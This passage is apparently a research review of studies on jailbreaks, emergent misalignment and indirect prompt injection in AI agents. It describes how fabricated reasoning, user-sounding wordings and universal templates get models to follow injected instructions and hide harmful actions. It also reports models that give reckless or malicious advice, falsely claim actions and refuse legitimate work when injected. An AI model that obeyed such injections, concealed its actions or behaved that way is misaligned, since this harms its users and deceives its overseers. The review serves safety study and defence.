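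The researchers also added an instruction to consider, before answering, whether a request was unsafe. The table shows average harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 5, without and with that instruction.

| Model and method | Direct request | After safety reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 5.00 | 2.70 |
| Qwen, fine-tuning | 4.8 | 4.1 |
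| Llama, fine-tuning | 4.9 | 2.5 |

In the reinforcement-learned Qwen, a short reminder lowered the harmfulness score to the minimum. The model could still tell that the requests were harmful, and the reminder made that judgment affect its answers again. The fine-tuned Qwen barely responded to the reminder. Kabir and Tiganj say the same of the fine-tuned models in general, but the fine-tuned Llama improved by 2.4 points, slightly more than the reinforcement-learned Llama. The fine-tuned Llama had also lost nearly all its ability to solve simple math problems, so some of its low scores may reflect confused answers. The difference in ratings therefore appears in both model families, but the difference in response to the reminder appears only in Qwen.

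The altered models also changed in ways unrelated to harmful requests. The table shows their accuracy on math problems, their scores on TruthfulQA (the test of common misconceptions), and the percentage of questions about nonexistent things that they answered as if those things were real.

| Model | Method | Math | TruthfulQA | Invented things accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 83.8 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
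| Qwen | Reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 60.0 | 98.8 |
| Qwen | Ablation | 84.7 | 60.2 | 75.5 |
| Qwen | Fine-tuning | 74.6 | 45.9 | 96.8 |
| Llama | None | 76.9 | 55.0 | 16.0 |
| Llama | Reinforcement learning | 77.5 | 45.0 | 97.0 |
| Llama | Ablation | 77.0 | 50.8 | 12.5 |
| Llama | Fine-tuning | 2.4 | 41.4 | 98.3 |

Reinforcement learning left math ability and the ratings of harm intact but had a large off-target effect on honesty. The trained models also claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of performing. The training had apparently taught them to accept almost anything, including requests they could not fulfill. Admitting a limit and refusing harm can change independently, since a little further training to admit such limits cut Llama's acceptance of invented things to 2.0 percent and Qwen's to 78.8 percent but left both models about as willing to comply with harmful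 requests.

Kabir and Tiganj trained each version only once and used considerably different settings for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The settings, rather than imitation itself, may therefore account for part of the greater damage from fine-tuning.

### Training on one category affects the others

The same study also tested whether the effects of harmful training spread between harm categories. For each of six categories, such as deception or security risks, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model on eight requests from that category alone. They then tested each model on 16 categories.

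Harmfulness averaged about 4.6 out of 5 across all the harm categories and was only slightly higher in the category used for training. The main exception was the model trained on privacy requests. Training on eight requests about one topic was usually enough to make a model comply with harmful requests on nearly every other topic. The failure was general across harm categories, but it may still have been narrow across kinds of behavior. Reinforcement learning on mixed requests had left the models' ratings of harm intact, though Kabir and Tiganj report those ratings only for the mixed training.

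This transfer is much broader than what Anil and colleagues found when they put examples about discrimination in Claude 2.0's context. Those examples did not get the model to answer requests about deception. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* offers a possible explanation for the broad effect of training. If a model encodes refusal similarly across categories but encodes harm more specifically, training that weakens refusal in one category will weaken it in the others. Examples in a context don't change the weights, so the model can still treat them as evidence about one topic.

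### Does a jailbroken model become less capable?

A jailbreak could also leave a model's recognition of harm intact but make its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss with questions that have known answers. They made models refuse harmless biology or math questions, used jailbreaks to get around the refusals, and checked whether the answers were correct. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

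jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The calculation leaves out questions that the model still refuses, so an attack's failure to stop refusals does not count as a loss of ability. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9 percent of a set of grade-school math problems. Under an attack that repeatedly rewrote the request, the tax reached 91 percent, so only about 8 percent of its answers were correct.

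The largest loss in any test was 92 percent, but many-shot jailbreaking caused little or none. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor guide to the size of the loss. Most attacks caused similar losses in versions of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters, so larger models were no better protected.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, the 2026 study of Claude models, found a different trend. Averaged over 28 jailbreaks and five sets of science questions, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its performance (20.4 percentage points), while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost 7.7 percent (7.1 points).

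The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in the Claude study encoded the question, and weaker models often failed to decode it, so a large part of Haiku's performance loss came from failing to read the question. The study also left out attacks in which another model rewrites the request, which had caused the largest losses in 2025. It therefore shows that more capable models lose less performance under the same fixed jailbreaks, but not that every attack now causes only a small loss.

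The best attack on Anthropic's separate safety filters reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2 percent. It added text before the question to mislead the filter and left the question unchanged. The researchers suggest that the model could ignore the added text and answer normally. The compromised context mainly affects the filter, so there is little reason to expect the model's own ability to decline.

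These results make lost competence a less likely explanation for off-target errors in a capable model that keeps nearly all of its accuracy, at least on short questions. Losses were larger on questions that require more reasoning, averaging 21.8 percent on the most demanding set and 12.0 percent on the least demanding. They may be larger still on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals by an average of 40 percent when it worked as an agent.

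## Can a few bad examples in the context make a model misaligned on unrelated questions?

Jailbreak studies mostly measure how many harmful questions a model answers. This method misses emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow bad habit and then behaves badly on unrelated questions, for example by giving reckless advice to someone who only says they are bored. Researchers first found it in models they had trained on bad examples, and later in models that had only been shown a few in context. In the best recent study, the in-context effect was strong in some models and absent in others, and it depended on whether the context presented the examples as behavior to continue.

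### The original finding

In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers to simple programming requests, each containing a security flaw that the answer did not mention. According to Evans's talk *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the model then sometimes responded to neutral questions by writing that AI should enslave humans, admiring Nazis or giving dangerous advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate of such responses at 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

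Training on secure code did not have this effect. Training on insecure code also did not have it on the same questions when the user had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security course. The insecure code was nearly the same with or without such a request, so the damage seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

### Losing refusal without losing other values

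Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. According to Evans, these jailbroken models showed "basically no misalignment" on the eight ordinary questions. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests but behaved badly on other questions. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests can therefore change separately from its behavior elsewhere. In *"Emergent misalignment" vs "Jailbroken models"*, the blogger yongzx notes the same contrast on wider tests, where the insecure-code models were less safe overall but refused more often than the jailbroken ones.

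Only 2 percent of the jailbroken models' training examples showed compliance with a harmful request, and the rest were harmless, so more thorough training might have done more damage. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger test in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse and had rewarded for answering everything. It scored 7 percent for misalignment on 44 questions, and its failures were confined to a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on bad advice made this model about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary GPT-4o.

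A model's refusals and its other values are partly linked. In the same study, reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice made models without safety training more misaligned than models with it. In Kabir and Tiganj's study, the models trained with reinforcement learning lost much of their honesty along with their refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) reports a side effect in a task that involved no refusals. Given identical evidence, two models with the refusal direction removed from their weights predicted rises in Polish shares more often than the originals did, by 12.2 and 7.4 percentage points. One also became slightly less confident and the other more confident. Optimism about share prices isn't a sign of bad values, but it shows that removing refusal can affect unrelated behavior.

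*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* suggests that fine-tuning on insecure code undid the controls added to GPT-4o and returned it to something closer to a plain text predictor, rather than making it misaligned. Repeating the training produced a chatty, inconsistent model whose answers often looked human-written. One of the original researchers replied that the secure-code model had also become less coherent without becoming misaligned. As further evidence against this reading, Evans reports that models that had never had chat training, and so had no such controls to lose, also became misaligned after training on insecure code, and more so than chat models tested in the same way.

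### Even the trained effect is uneven

Emergent misalignment spreads well beyond the training topic, but not equally to every question. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how close 822 user prompts were to the bad training data in the original model's activations. After training, the models gave worse answers to closer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting the training examples in another format with the same content, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

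Ordinary tests can also miss misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and normal chat. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When they added a system prompt requesting the answers as Python text, the rate rose to 22.3 percent. Harmless wording in the context can therefore trigger bad behavior learned in training. The in-context version is different because the bad behavior comes entirely from the text the model reads, not from its training.

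### The same eight answers, shown in two ways

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, credit Afonin and colleagues with showing that examples in the context can cause emergent misalignment. They say Afonin's team explained the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, but argue that the team's prompts combined harmful answers with a layout that cued the model to write the next one.

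To separate these, Liu and colleagues kept the harmful answers fixed and changed how the context presented them. In one condition, the context showed eight questions with harmful answers as the assistant's own examples, followed by a new question and a space for its answer. In the other, it showed the same eight answers without their questions, as excerpts from documents to consult. The answers gave either risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. For each topic, the researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers and tested each set with 64 questions, which made 640 replies per condition.

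The main test used Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. On a sample of 320 answers labelled by people who did not know which experimental condition each answer came from, the judge identified 85 percent of the misaligned answers and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of the rest.

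| Topic of the harmful answers | Test questions | Assistant's examples | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% |
| Extreme sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% |
| Extreme sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% |

Over all 64 questions, presenting the answers as examples raised the misalignment rate by 30.0 points for finance and 31.6 for sports. All ten sets raised the rate in both topics, by 11 to 44 points.

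Some of the 64 questions involve money or physical danger, so bad answers to them could be ordinary transfer within a topic. Using the wording alone, without looking at the results, Liu and colleagues selected 35 questions unrelated to finance, physical risk, health, crime or acute distress. The effect barely shrank on these questions. The counts imply that the other 29 had a misalignment rate of about 33 percent with both the finance and the sports examples. With those 29 as the target, the off-target ratio is 0.83 for finance and 0.90 for sports, which is close to uniform weakening. The 29 questions are only a rough stand-in for the target, because they cover medicine and crime as well as the topics of the examples.

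The effect varied by question. Only 21 of the 35 unrelated questions had more misaligned answers after the finance examples than after the documents, and 22 did after the sports examples. The effect was larger on 35 new questions from a public collection designed to bring out bad traits, ranging from 51 to 68 points across four text layouts. It also depended on the content of the examples. In a smaller test with one fixed set of answers per topic, bad medical advice produced misaligned answers only 4.7 percent of the time.

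### An invitation to continue

The two conditions differed in several ways, so Liu and colleagues changed the presentation step by step. They used the same eight finance answers in every version and collected 128 replies for each.

| How the context presented the harmful answers | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| Assistant's examples | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
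| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of assistant replies | 3.9% |
| Log of assistant replies, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect by itself. Documents were harmless when the model only read them, but they caused more misalignment than any other version when the prompt included an instruction to imitate them.

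A further experiment tested whether that instruction would make any text harmful. The researchers wrote safe advice to match each harmful answer in length to within two words, then presented both kinds as documents, with and without the instruction. On the 35 unrelated questions, harmful documents with the instruction produced misaligned replies 54.3 percent of the time for both topics. Without the instruction, the rate was 0 percent for finance and 1.4 percent for sports. Safe documents produced no misaligned replies with or without the instruction. Frequent misalignment therefore required both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

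This is strong evidence that harmful text in a context doesn't weaken safety just by being there, since a model can read dangerous advice and keep giving good advice. But the instruction was to keep the text's attitude and decision rule as well as its style, so it partly called for reckless answers on unrelated subjects. The plain examples contained no such instruction and still changed about three in ten answers, so they are better evidence of unexpected generalization.

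### Assistant history and tool results

Liu and colleagues then placed the harmful answers in real conversation histories, either as the assistant's earlier replies or as results returned by a tool. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers to the fresh questions, each based on 105 answers.

| Model | Topic | Assistant history | With instruction to continue | Tool results | With instruction to continue |
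|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 4.8 | 52.4 | 0.0 | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports | 1.0 | 45.7 | 1.0 | 45.7 |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 0.0 | 35.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | Sports | 0.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Neither kind of history had much effect without the instruction. With it, Gemini continued the bad pattern from either source, while Grok continued the pattern when it appeared to be Grok's own behavior, but mostly not when it came from tool results. The difference for Grok was large, at 34 points for finance and 17 for sports, but it was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

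The true rates may be higher than those in the table. A human rater checked 11 of Gemini's answers to the instruction and found all of them misaligned, while the automated judge had flagged only two. The rater's full sample deliberately included hard cases, so it cannot be used to correct the table.

Two attacks that told Gemini to continue the bad pattern, one of them with a false claim of authority, produced misaligned answers 40 to 56 percent of the time. Adding a system message that marked the block of bad examples as untrusted evidence, with the user's message unchanged, reduced this to 0 of 105 answers for each attack and topic. The model could still use the block as a source of facts. In a separate test with the same kind of system message, it found a code hidden in the block in all 64 attempts. The true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as 3.5 percent, and the researchers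 did not test attacks adapted to the defense.

Mixing in safe text also seems to narrow the effect. In a test with a search system, Gemini received eight retrieved documents per question, and about a quarter of those on finance were harmful. Instructing Gemini to follow the documents raised the share of unsafe answers to finance questions from 1.0 to 18.8 percent. On the full set of 64 broad questions, only 4.5 percent of the coherent answers were misaligned, and the increase was not statistically significant. In a much smaller sports test, however, 11 of 22 coherent answers showed broad misalignment.

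### Models that showed no effect

Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested did not become misaligned in this way. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either condition. Kimi K2.5 showed a weak effect after examples of false beliefs and almost none after bad financial advice. Several open-weight Qwen and Mistral models mostly refused to follow the examples or became incoherent, even when given 128 examples.

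The results for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 come from a quick screen with 32 answers per condition. Zero misaligned answers out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent. Grok's rate in the full finance test was 10.9 percent, so the screen could have missed an effect of that size, but an effect as large as Gemini's is very unlikely.

With one set of finance examples, Gemini's rate of misaligned answers was about 40 percent with two to eight examples, then fell to 27 percent with 16 and 8 percent with 64 as refusals became more common. Many-shot jailbreaking, by contrast, usually works better with more examples. Gemini may have refused more often because a long run of reckless answers looks more like an attack. But this result comes from only one set, so the decline could also be due to the particular examples added.

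### A bad character, or an instruction followed?

One explanation is that the model infers from the examples what kind of character it is supposed to be. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that language models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Harmful answers are unlikely from a helpful assistant but much more likely from a reckless or malicious one. If the model treats the harmful answers in its context as evidence about its own character, it would probably answer unrelated questions as a reckless or malicious assistant would.

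A few examples can shift such an inference substantially, as in the account of many-shot jailbreaking. If the probability that the assistant is reckless starts at 0.1 percent and each bad answer doubles the odds, eight answers raise it to about 20 percent. If someone else wrote the answers, they aren't evidence about the assistant, so the probability stays at 0.1 percent. That would explain the gap between examples and documents.

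This explanation fits the other results less well. A log of the assistant's own replies is direct evidence about its character, yet it led to misaligned answers only 3.9 percent of the time, and real assistant turns did so at most 4.8 percent of the time. Documents by other people led to misaligned answers far more often when the model was told to imitate them. Whether the model treated the text as a pattern to continue mattered more than who wrote it.

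Liu and colleagues accept that generic instruction following could explain their factorial results. A model that obeys an instruction to continue a pattern will give harmful answers after harmful text and safe answers after safe text, even if it has nothing like a character. I think this is the better explanation for the high rates under explicit instructions. When the context contains examples but no explicit instruction, the model would also have to infer the instruction from the layout, and it might then learn a simple rule such as "give reckless advice" and apply it everywhere.

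The kind of misbehavior could help distinguish the two accounts. When asked about loneliness after moving abroad, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family, which looks like the same reckless advice on a new subject. When asked how society should treat criminals, Grok proposed executing all of them whatever their crime, which is harder to describe as reckless advice. A single misalignment score combines both kinds of answer. Scoring them separately would show whether the examples spread one style of advice or change the values that the model expresses more widely.

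### What the inside of the model adds

Research on trained models gives the character account more support. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after bad training. They found ten features that strongly controlled misalignment and called the most effective one a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models, where strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.

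Nadaf looked for such a structure in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model before any bad training. He gave the model identical text attributed to either a reckless or a careful speaker and recorded the difference in its activations. Removing the resulting directions throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the model without the bad training raised misaligned answers to as much as 45.4 percent. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior, so it did not isolate the broad effect. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating it in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*. They deleted a small set of weights before training, which reduced misalignment on other topics but still let the model learn the narrow task. Deleting weights chosen for one topic usually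 helped with others too.

Li and colleagues dispute that one general evil persona explains all these results. A model they trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. If both kinds of training had produced the same character along the same direction, removing either direction should have lowered the rate. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep any character consistent.

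They also compared training on insecure code with an instruction to be evil and with eight evil examples in the context. Only training made answers worse when prompts were closer to the insecure-code data. They conclude that emergent misalignment from training differs from a persona change caused by a prompt. The comparison is weaker evidence about the in-context examples, because those were evil answers to general questions and there was no reason to expect them to affect prompts about code most.

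There is little comparable evidence from inside models for the in-context effect. Liu and colleagues found a direction in the open model gpt-oss-20B that was strongly active when harmful text came with an instruction to continue it. Adding that direction did not make the model misaligned, and subtracting it worked no better than subtracting unrelated directions. The researchers therefore do not claim that it causes the behavior.

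The character account may also fit some models better than others. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, which summarizes the theory, raises the possibility that longer post-training will make models less persona-like. That could explain why GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 showed no effect, but so could training that taught them to distrust bad examples in their context. No published comparison distinguishes between these explanations.

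## Does a prompt injection weaken safety or only redirect the task?

A prompt injection often doesn't have to overcome a refusal, as a jailbreak does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark another message as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking a message as read is routine and would be appropriate if the user had asked for it, so safety training gives the assistant no reason to refuse. The assistant's mistake is to treat a stranger's instruction as its user's. If the hidden message is about a contract deadline, the user could miss the deadline.

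An assistant that makes this mistake has obeyed the wrong party, but it may otherwise still behave safely. Whether injections usually leave other safe behavior intact depends on why models follow them, what else changes when they do, and whether harmful instructions work as well as harmless ones.

### Text that sounds like the user

Chat models receive each piece of text inside tags that mark its role, such as user message, tool result or the model's own reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer a text's role mainly from how it sounds, and that injections exploit this. They call the error role confusion.

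To measure it, they trained probes on passages of ordinary web text, wrapping each passage in the tags of five roles in turn. The words were the same in every role, so the probes could learn only how the tags changed the model's activations. For each new token, a probe gives the probability that it belongs to each role. The researchers call the probability for the user role "Userness".

The researchers applied the probes to 200 real conversations in four open-weight models. Text written by users scored 76 to 88 percent for Userness even when the researchers tagged it as a tool result, and the probes never gave it more than a 20 percent probability of being one. In these tests, the style of the text affected the scores much more than the tag did.

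Ye and colleagues then tested whether Userness predicts which injections work. An agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) had to summarize a web page containing a hidden command to upload a private file. The researchers surrounded the command with 212 different wordings, some of which claimed that it came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2 percent in the lowest band of Userness to 70 percent in the highest. The command itself stayed the same, so differences in the harm of the requested action can't explain the rise.

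The wordings may also have affected success in other ways, for example by making the command seem more urgent. But Userness still predicted success among wordings that all claimed to come from the user. Changing Userness directly in the activations, with the text unchanged, would better test whether it affects success.

Role confusion can also defeat refusals. The researchers' own attack adds fabricated reasoning, written in the target model's style, to a user's message or a tool result. Six OpenAI models complied with at most 4 percent of 313 harmful requests when asked plainly or attacked with standard jailbreaks. Under the new attack, the three GPT-5 models complied with 17 to 52 percent and the other three with more than 80 percent. Absurd justifications in the fabricated reasoning worked about as well as plausible ones. Rewriting the same arguments in a different style cut the average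 success rate from 61 to 10 percent.

The effect of role confusion may therefore depend on which role the text imitates. A user can direct the task but can't normally authorize harmful help, so text that the model mistakes for a user's should only redirect it. The model's own reasoning affects whether it complies, so text that it mistakes for that reasoning can stop it from refusing. But the researchers wrote new reasoning for each request, so their results do not show that the attack weakens refusals of other requests.

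### Recognizing an injection and following it anyway

A model may also follow an injection that it has recognized. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 634 turns in which a probe detected from the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small model, that it had just read an injection. GPT-5.4 then classified Qwen's written reasoning and next action.

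| What Qwen3-8B did | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the risk but did not defend against it | 298 | 47.0% |
| Did not mention the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| Recognized the risk and acted safely | 140 | 22.1% |

In nearly half of the turns, the model described the risk but took no effective defensive action. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) cites this result as a reason to treat the presence of an injection, the model's recognition of it, and the success of the attack as separate events. This resembles the behavior of jailbroken models that still recognize harm but no longer refuse.

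The first two rows do not add up to an attack success rate. Dong and colleagues report that turns in the last row predicted the attack's final failure with 92.9 percent precision and 47.8 percent recall. These figures imply that about 272 of the 634 turns came from runs in which the attack eventually failed, and that the model had not defended itself in about 142 of those 272. The sample also came from two of the hardest test settings, and Qwen3-8B was the most vulnerable of the eight models in the study. Across all settings, it followed 24.1 percent of the injections it encountered, while the much larger GLM-5.2 followed 0.4 percent.

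A short reminder was often enough to make a model resist an injection it had recognized. When the probe detected an injection, the researchers started the model's reasoning with a few sentences about not carrying out tasks from tool results. On difficult tests, attack success fell from 47.2 to 2.9 percent with Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 percent to zero with Qwen3.5-27B. Success on normal tasks changed little, rising from 65.6 to 69.1 percent with Qwen3-8B and falling from 92.4 to 89.7 percent with Qwen3.5-27B.

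These recoveries suggest that the models still had the knowledge they needed but had failed to act on it. A few failures remained even with the reminder. In some, the model wrote that it should ignore the injected task and then carried it out in its next tool call.

### Refusing, ignoring or never reading the injection

An injection can fail because the model rejects it, ignores it as irrelevant, abandons the user's task or finishes without reading it. An attack success rate counts all four as failed attacks, even though abandoning the task harms the user. And if the model never reads the injection, the result doesn't show whether it would have resisted.

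In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models as agents on 40 computer tasks, such as fixing bugs and organizing files. They hid 56 instructions in material the agents might read while working. Over 26,220 runs without added defenses, the models followed the hidden instruction 19.6 percent of the time on average. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0 percent of its runs. So in most runs, the agent neither followed the hidden instruction nor explicitly refused.

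Agents rarely refused, and when they did, they usually failed to complete the user's task. In an earlier version of the data, the automated judge found 100 refusals in 37,836 runs, and in 98 of those 100 the agent did not complete the task. Some agents had believed a fake business rule or a false error message planted by the attacker, who may have wanted them to stop working.

Agents explicitly recognized the injection in 14 of the runs that the researchers reviewed, and none of those 14 runs completed the task. Recognition may not be why they failed, because 13 of the 14 came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a spending limit cut that model's runs short. In one of its runs, the agent named the injection, declined it and went on with the user's work, but the judge still recorded a refusal.

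GPT-5 often followed the injection and completed the user's task in the same run. It followed the injection in 26.3 percent of its attacked runs but completed the user's task in 94.3 percent of them, compared with 92.5 percent without an attack. Even if all the runs where it didn't complete the user's task were ones where it followed the injection, it still completed the task in at least 78 percent of the runs where it followed the injection. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 often treats injected instructions as legitimate steps in its task. If so, the injection adds to the user's task without replacing it, and the model stays competent and helpful to its user.

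Task completion fell more for other models. Among the 18 models tested both with and without attacks, the average fell from 63.2 to 52.7 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed only 8.4 percent of injections, but its completion rate fell by 22.4 points, from 75.0 to 52.6 percent. Most of that drop must have come from runs in which the judge found no compromise. An injection may therefore disrupt an agent that does not follow it, although the 75.0 percent comes from only 40 runs and is uncertain by several points.

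An attacker's goal can also be disruption itself. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies injected content that makes an agent refuse legitimate work. Because these attacks increase refusals, a test that measures safety only by refusal rate would wrongly record an improvement.

### How often agents never see the attack

Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, distinguished runs where the model resisted the injection from runs where it never encountered it. The main test used GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, in 20 scenarios. Rashidi placed the injection in the output of one of the first five tools. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome.

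| Position of the injection | Never reached it | Reached it but did not follow it | Followed it | Share followed when reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | 2 | 6 | 12 | 67% |
| Second tool | 13 | 3 | 4 | 57% |
| Third tool | 13 | 5 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth tool | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth tool | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The overall success rate fell from 60 percent at the first position to zero at the fourth and fifth, mostly because agents finished their work before they reached the injection. Every task had a planned sequence of only three tools. Rashidi found no consistent trend in the number of agents that resisted. Among agents that reached the injection, the share that followed it fell with depth (last column), but only seven agents reached it at each of the second and third positions, so the apparent increase in resistance may be due to chance.

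The same distinction matters for Claude Haiku 4.5, which never followed an injection in these scenarios. When the injection was in the first tool's output, 9 of the 20 runs used no tools and so never encountered it. The other 11 used at least one tool and did not follow the injection. Zero successes in 11 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 28 percent, so the overall result of zero in 20 overstates the evidence that the model resists injections.

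### Do harmful or irrelevant instructions fail more often?

If an injection switched off safety in general, a harmful instruction should work about as well as a harmless one. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on this in *On Task, Off Track*, although they designed their benchmark to test whether models that reject obviously irrelevant instructions would also reject small changes to a legitimate answer.

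Suppose a user asks a model to write a public workshop announcement from planning notes and leave out private contact details. An irrelevant injection in the notes might be an instruction to print an unrelated word instead. A closely related but incorrect injection might be an instruction to change the starting time, and a closely related and harmful one might be an instruction to add the organizer's private phone number.

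The researchers tested seven models on ten sets of language tasks and made three attempts per task for each kind of injection. The irrelevant instructions came from an existing benchmark. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which at least one attempt worked.

| Model | Existing, mostly unrelated targets | Related but incorrect | Related and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 3.2 | 36.7 | 18.4 |
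| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 | 33.0 | 13.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 | 19.2 | 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | 35.7 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 | 51.3 | 32.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 | 36.2 | 14.5 |

How far an instruction was from the task made a large difference to whether the models followed it. The models seem to have rejected mainly instructions that looked out of place. If they had rejected instructions because they came from a document, the three columns should be about equal. Even Meta-SecAlign, which its developers trained to resist injections, followed related but incorrect instructions on more than a third of the tasks. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that current defenses rely more on recognizing familiar attacks than on identifying where text came from.

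Every model also followed related instructions less often when they were harmful than when they were merely incorrect, and the same was true in both sets of agent tasks. In one set, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 32.4 percent of incorrect instructions and 5.7 percent of harmful ones. The most likely explanation is that some caution about harm survives the injection, so a model can mistake an instruction for its user's and still refuse it, as it would if the user had given it.

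Differences in the targets' probability may also explain part of that gap. Gong and colleagues used one of the models to measure how much less probable each target was than the legitimate answer. The median difference was 53 to 74 percent smaller for incorrect targets than for the existing ones, but only 45 to 61 percent smaller for harmful targets. Relative to the legitimate answers, the harmful targets were therefore somewhat less probable than the incorrect ones, which may have made them easier to reject.

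Many of the harmful targets were also subtle. In a banking task, raising a recurring payment from 50 to 51 counted as harmful, while scheduling it a day late counted as incorrect. These results therefore provide little evidence about openly dangerous instructions. A better test would compare harmful and harmless instructions that are equally relevant to the user's task, and repeat the comparison at different levels of relevance.

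Rashidi's paper suggests that safety training suppresses obviously damaging actions, such as deleting files, more reliably than it suppresses sending data to a stranger, but the numbers are too small to establish this. With the injection in the first tool's output, deletion and changes to access rights succeeded in 4 of 8 scenarios, compared with 8 of 12 for the other actions.

### One injection, many target actions

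A single injection technique can serve many purposes. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to inject 13 models, mostly from 2025. The 41 scenarios covered office tools, programming and computer use. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave it out of its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because actions the agent disclosed usually didn't count, agents probably took harmful actions more often than these rates suggest.

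Some attack templates from the competition worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviors and on several model families. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier competition. Most successful attacks there were specific to one behavior and one model, but one injection caused violations on 58 percent of the behaviors tested with Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 33 percent with Llama 3.3 70B.

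These templates, which resemble universal jailbreaks, show that the same trick can make a model accept many different instructions. Role confusion predicts this if the trick makes text sound authoritative. But the attacker names the desired action each time, so the templates aren't evidence that an agent tricked into one action becomes more willing to take another.

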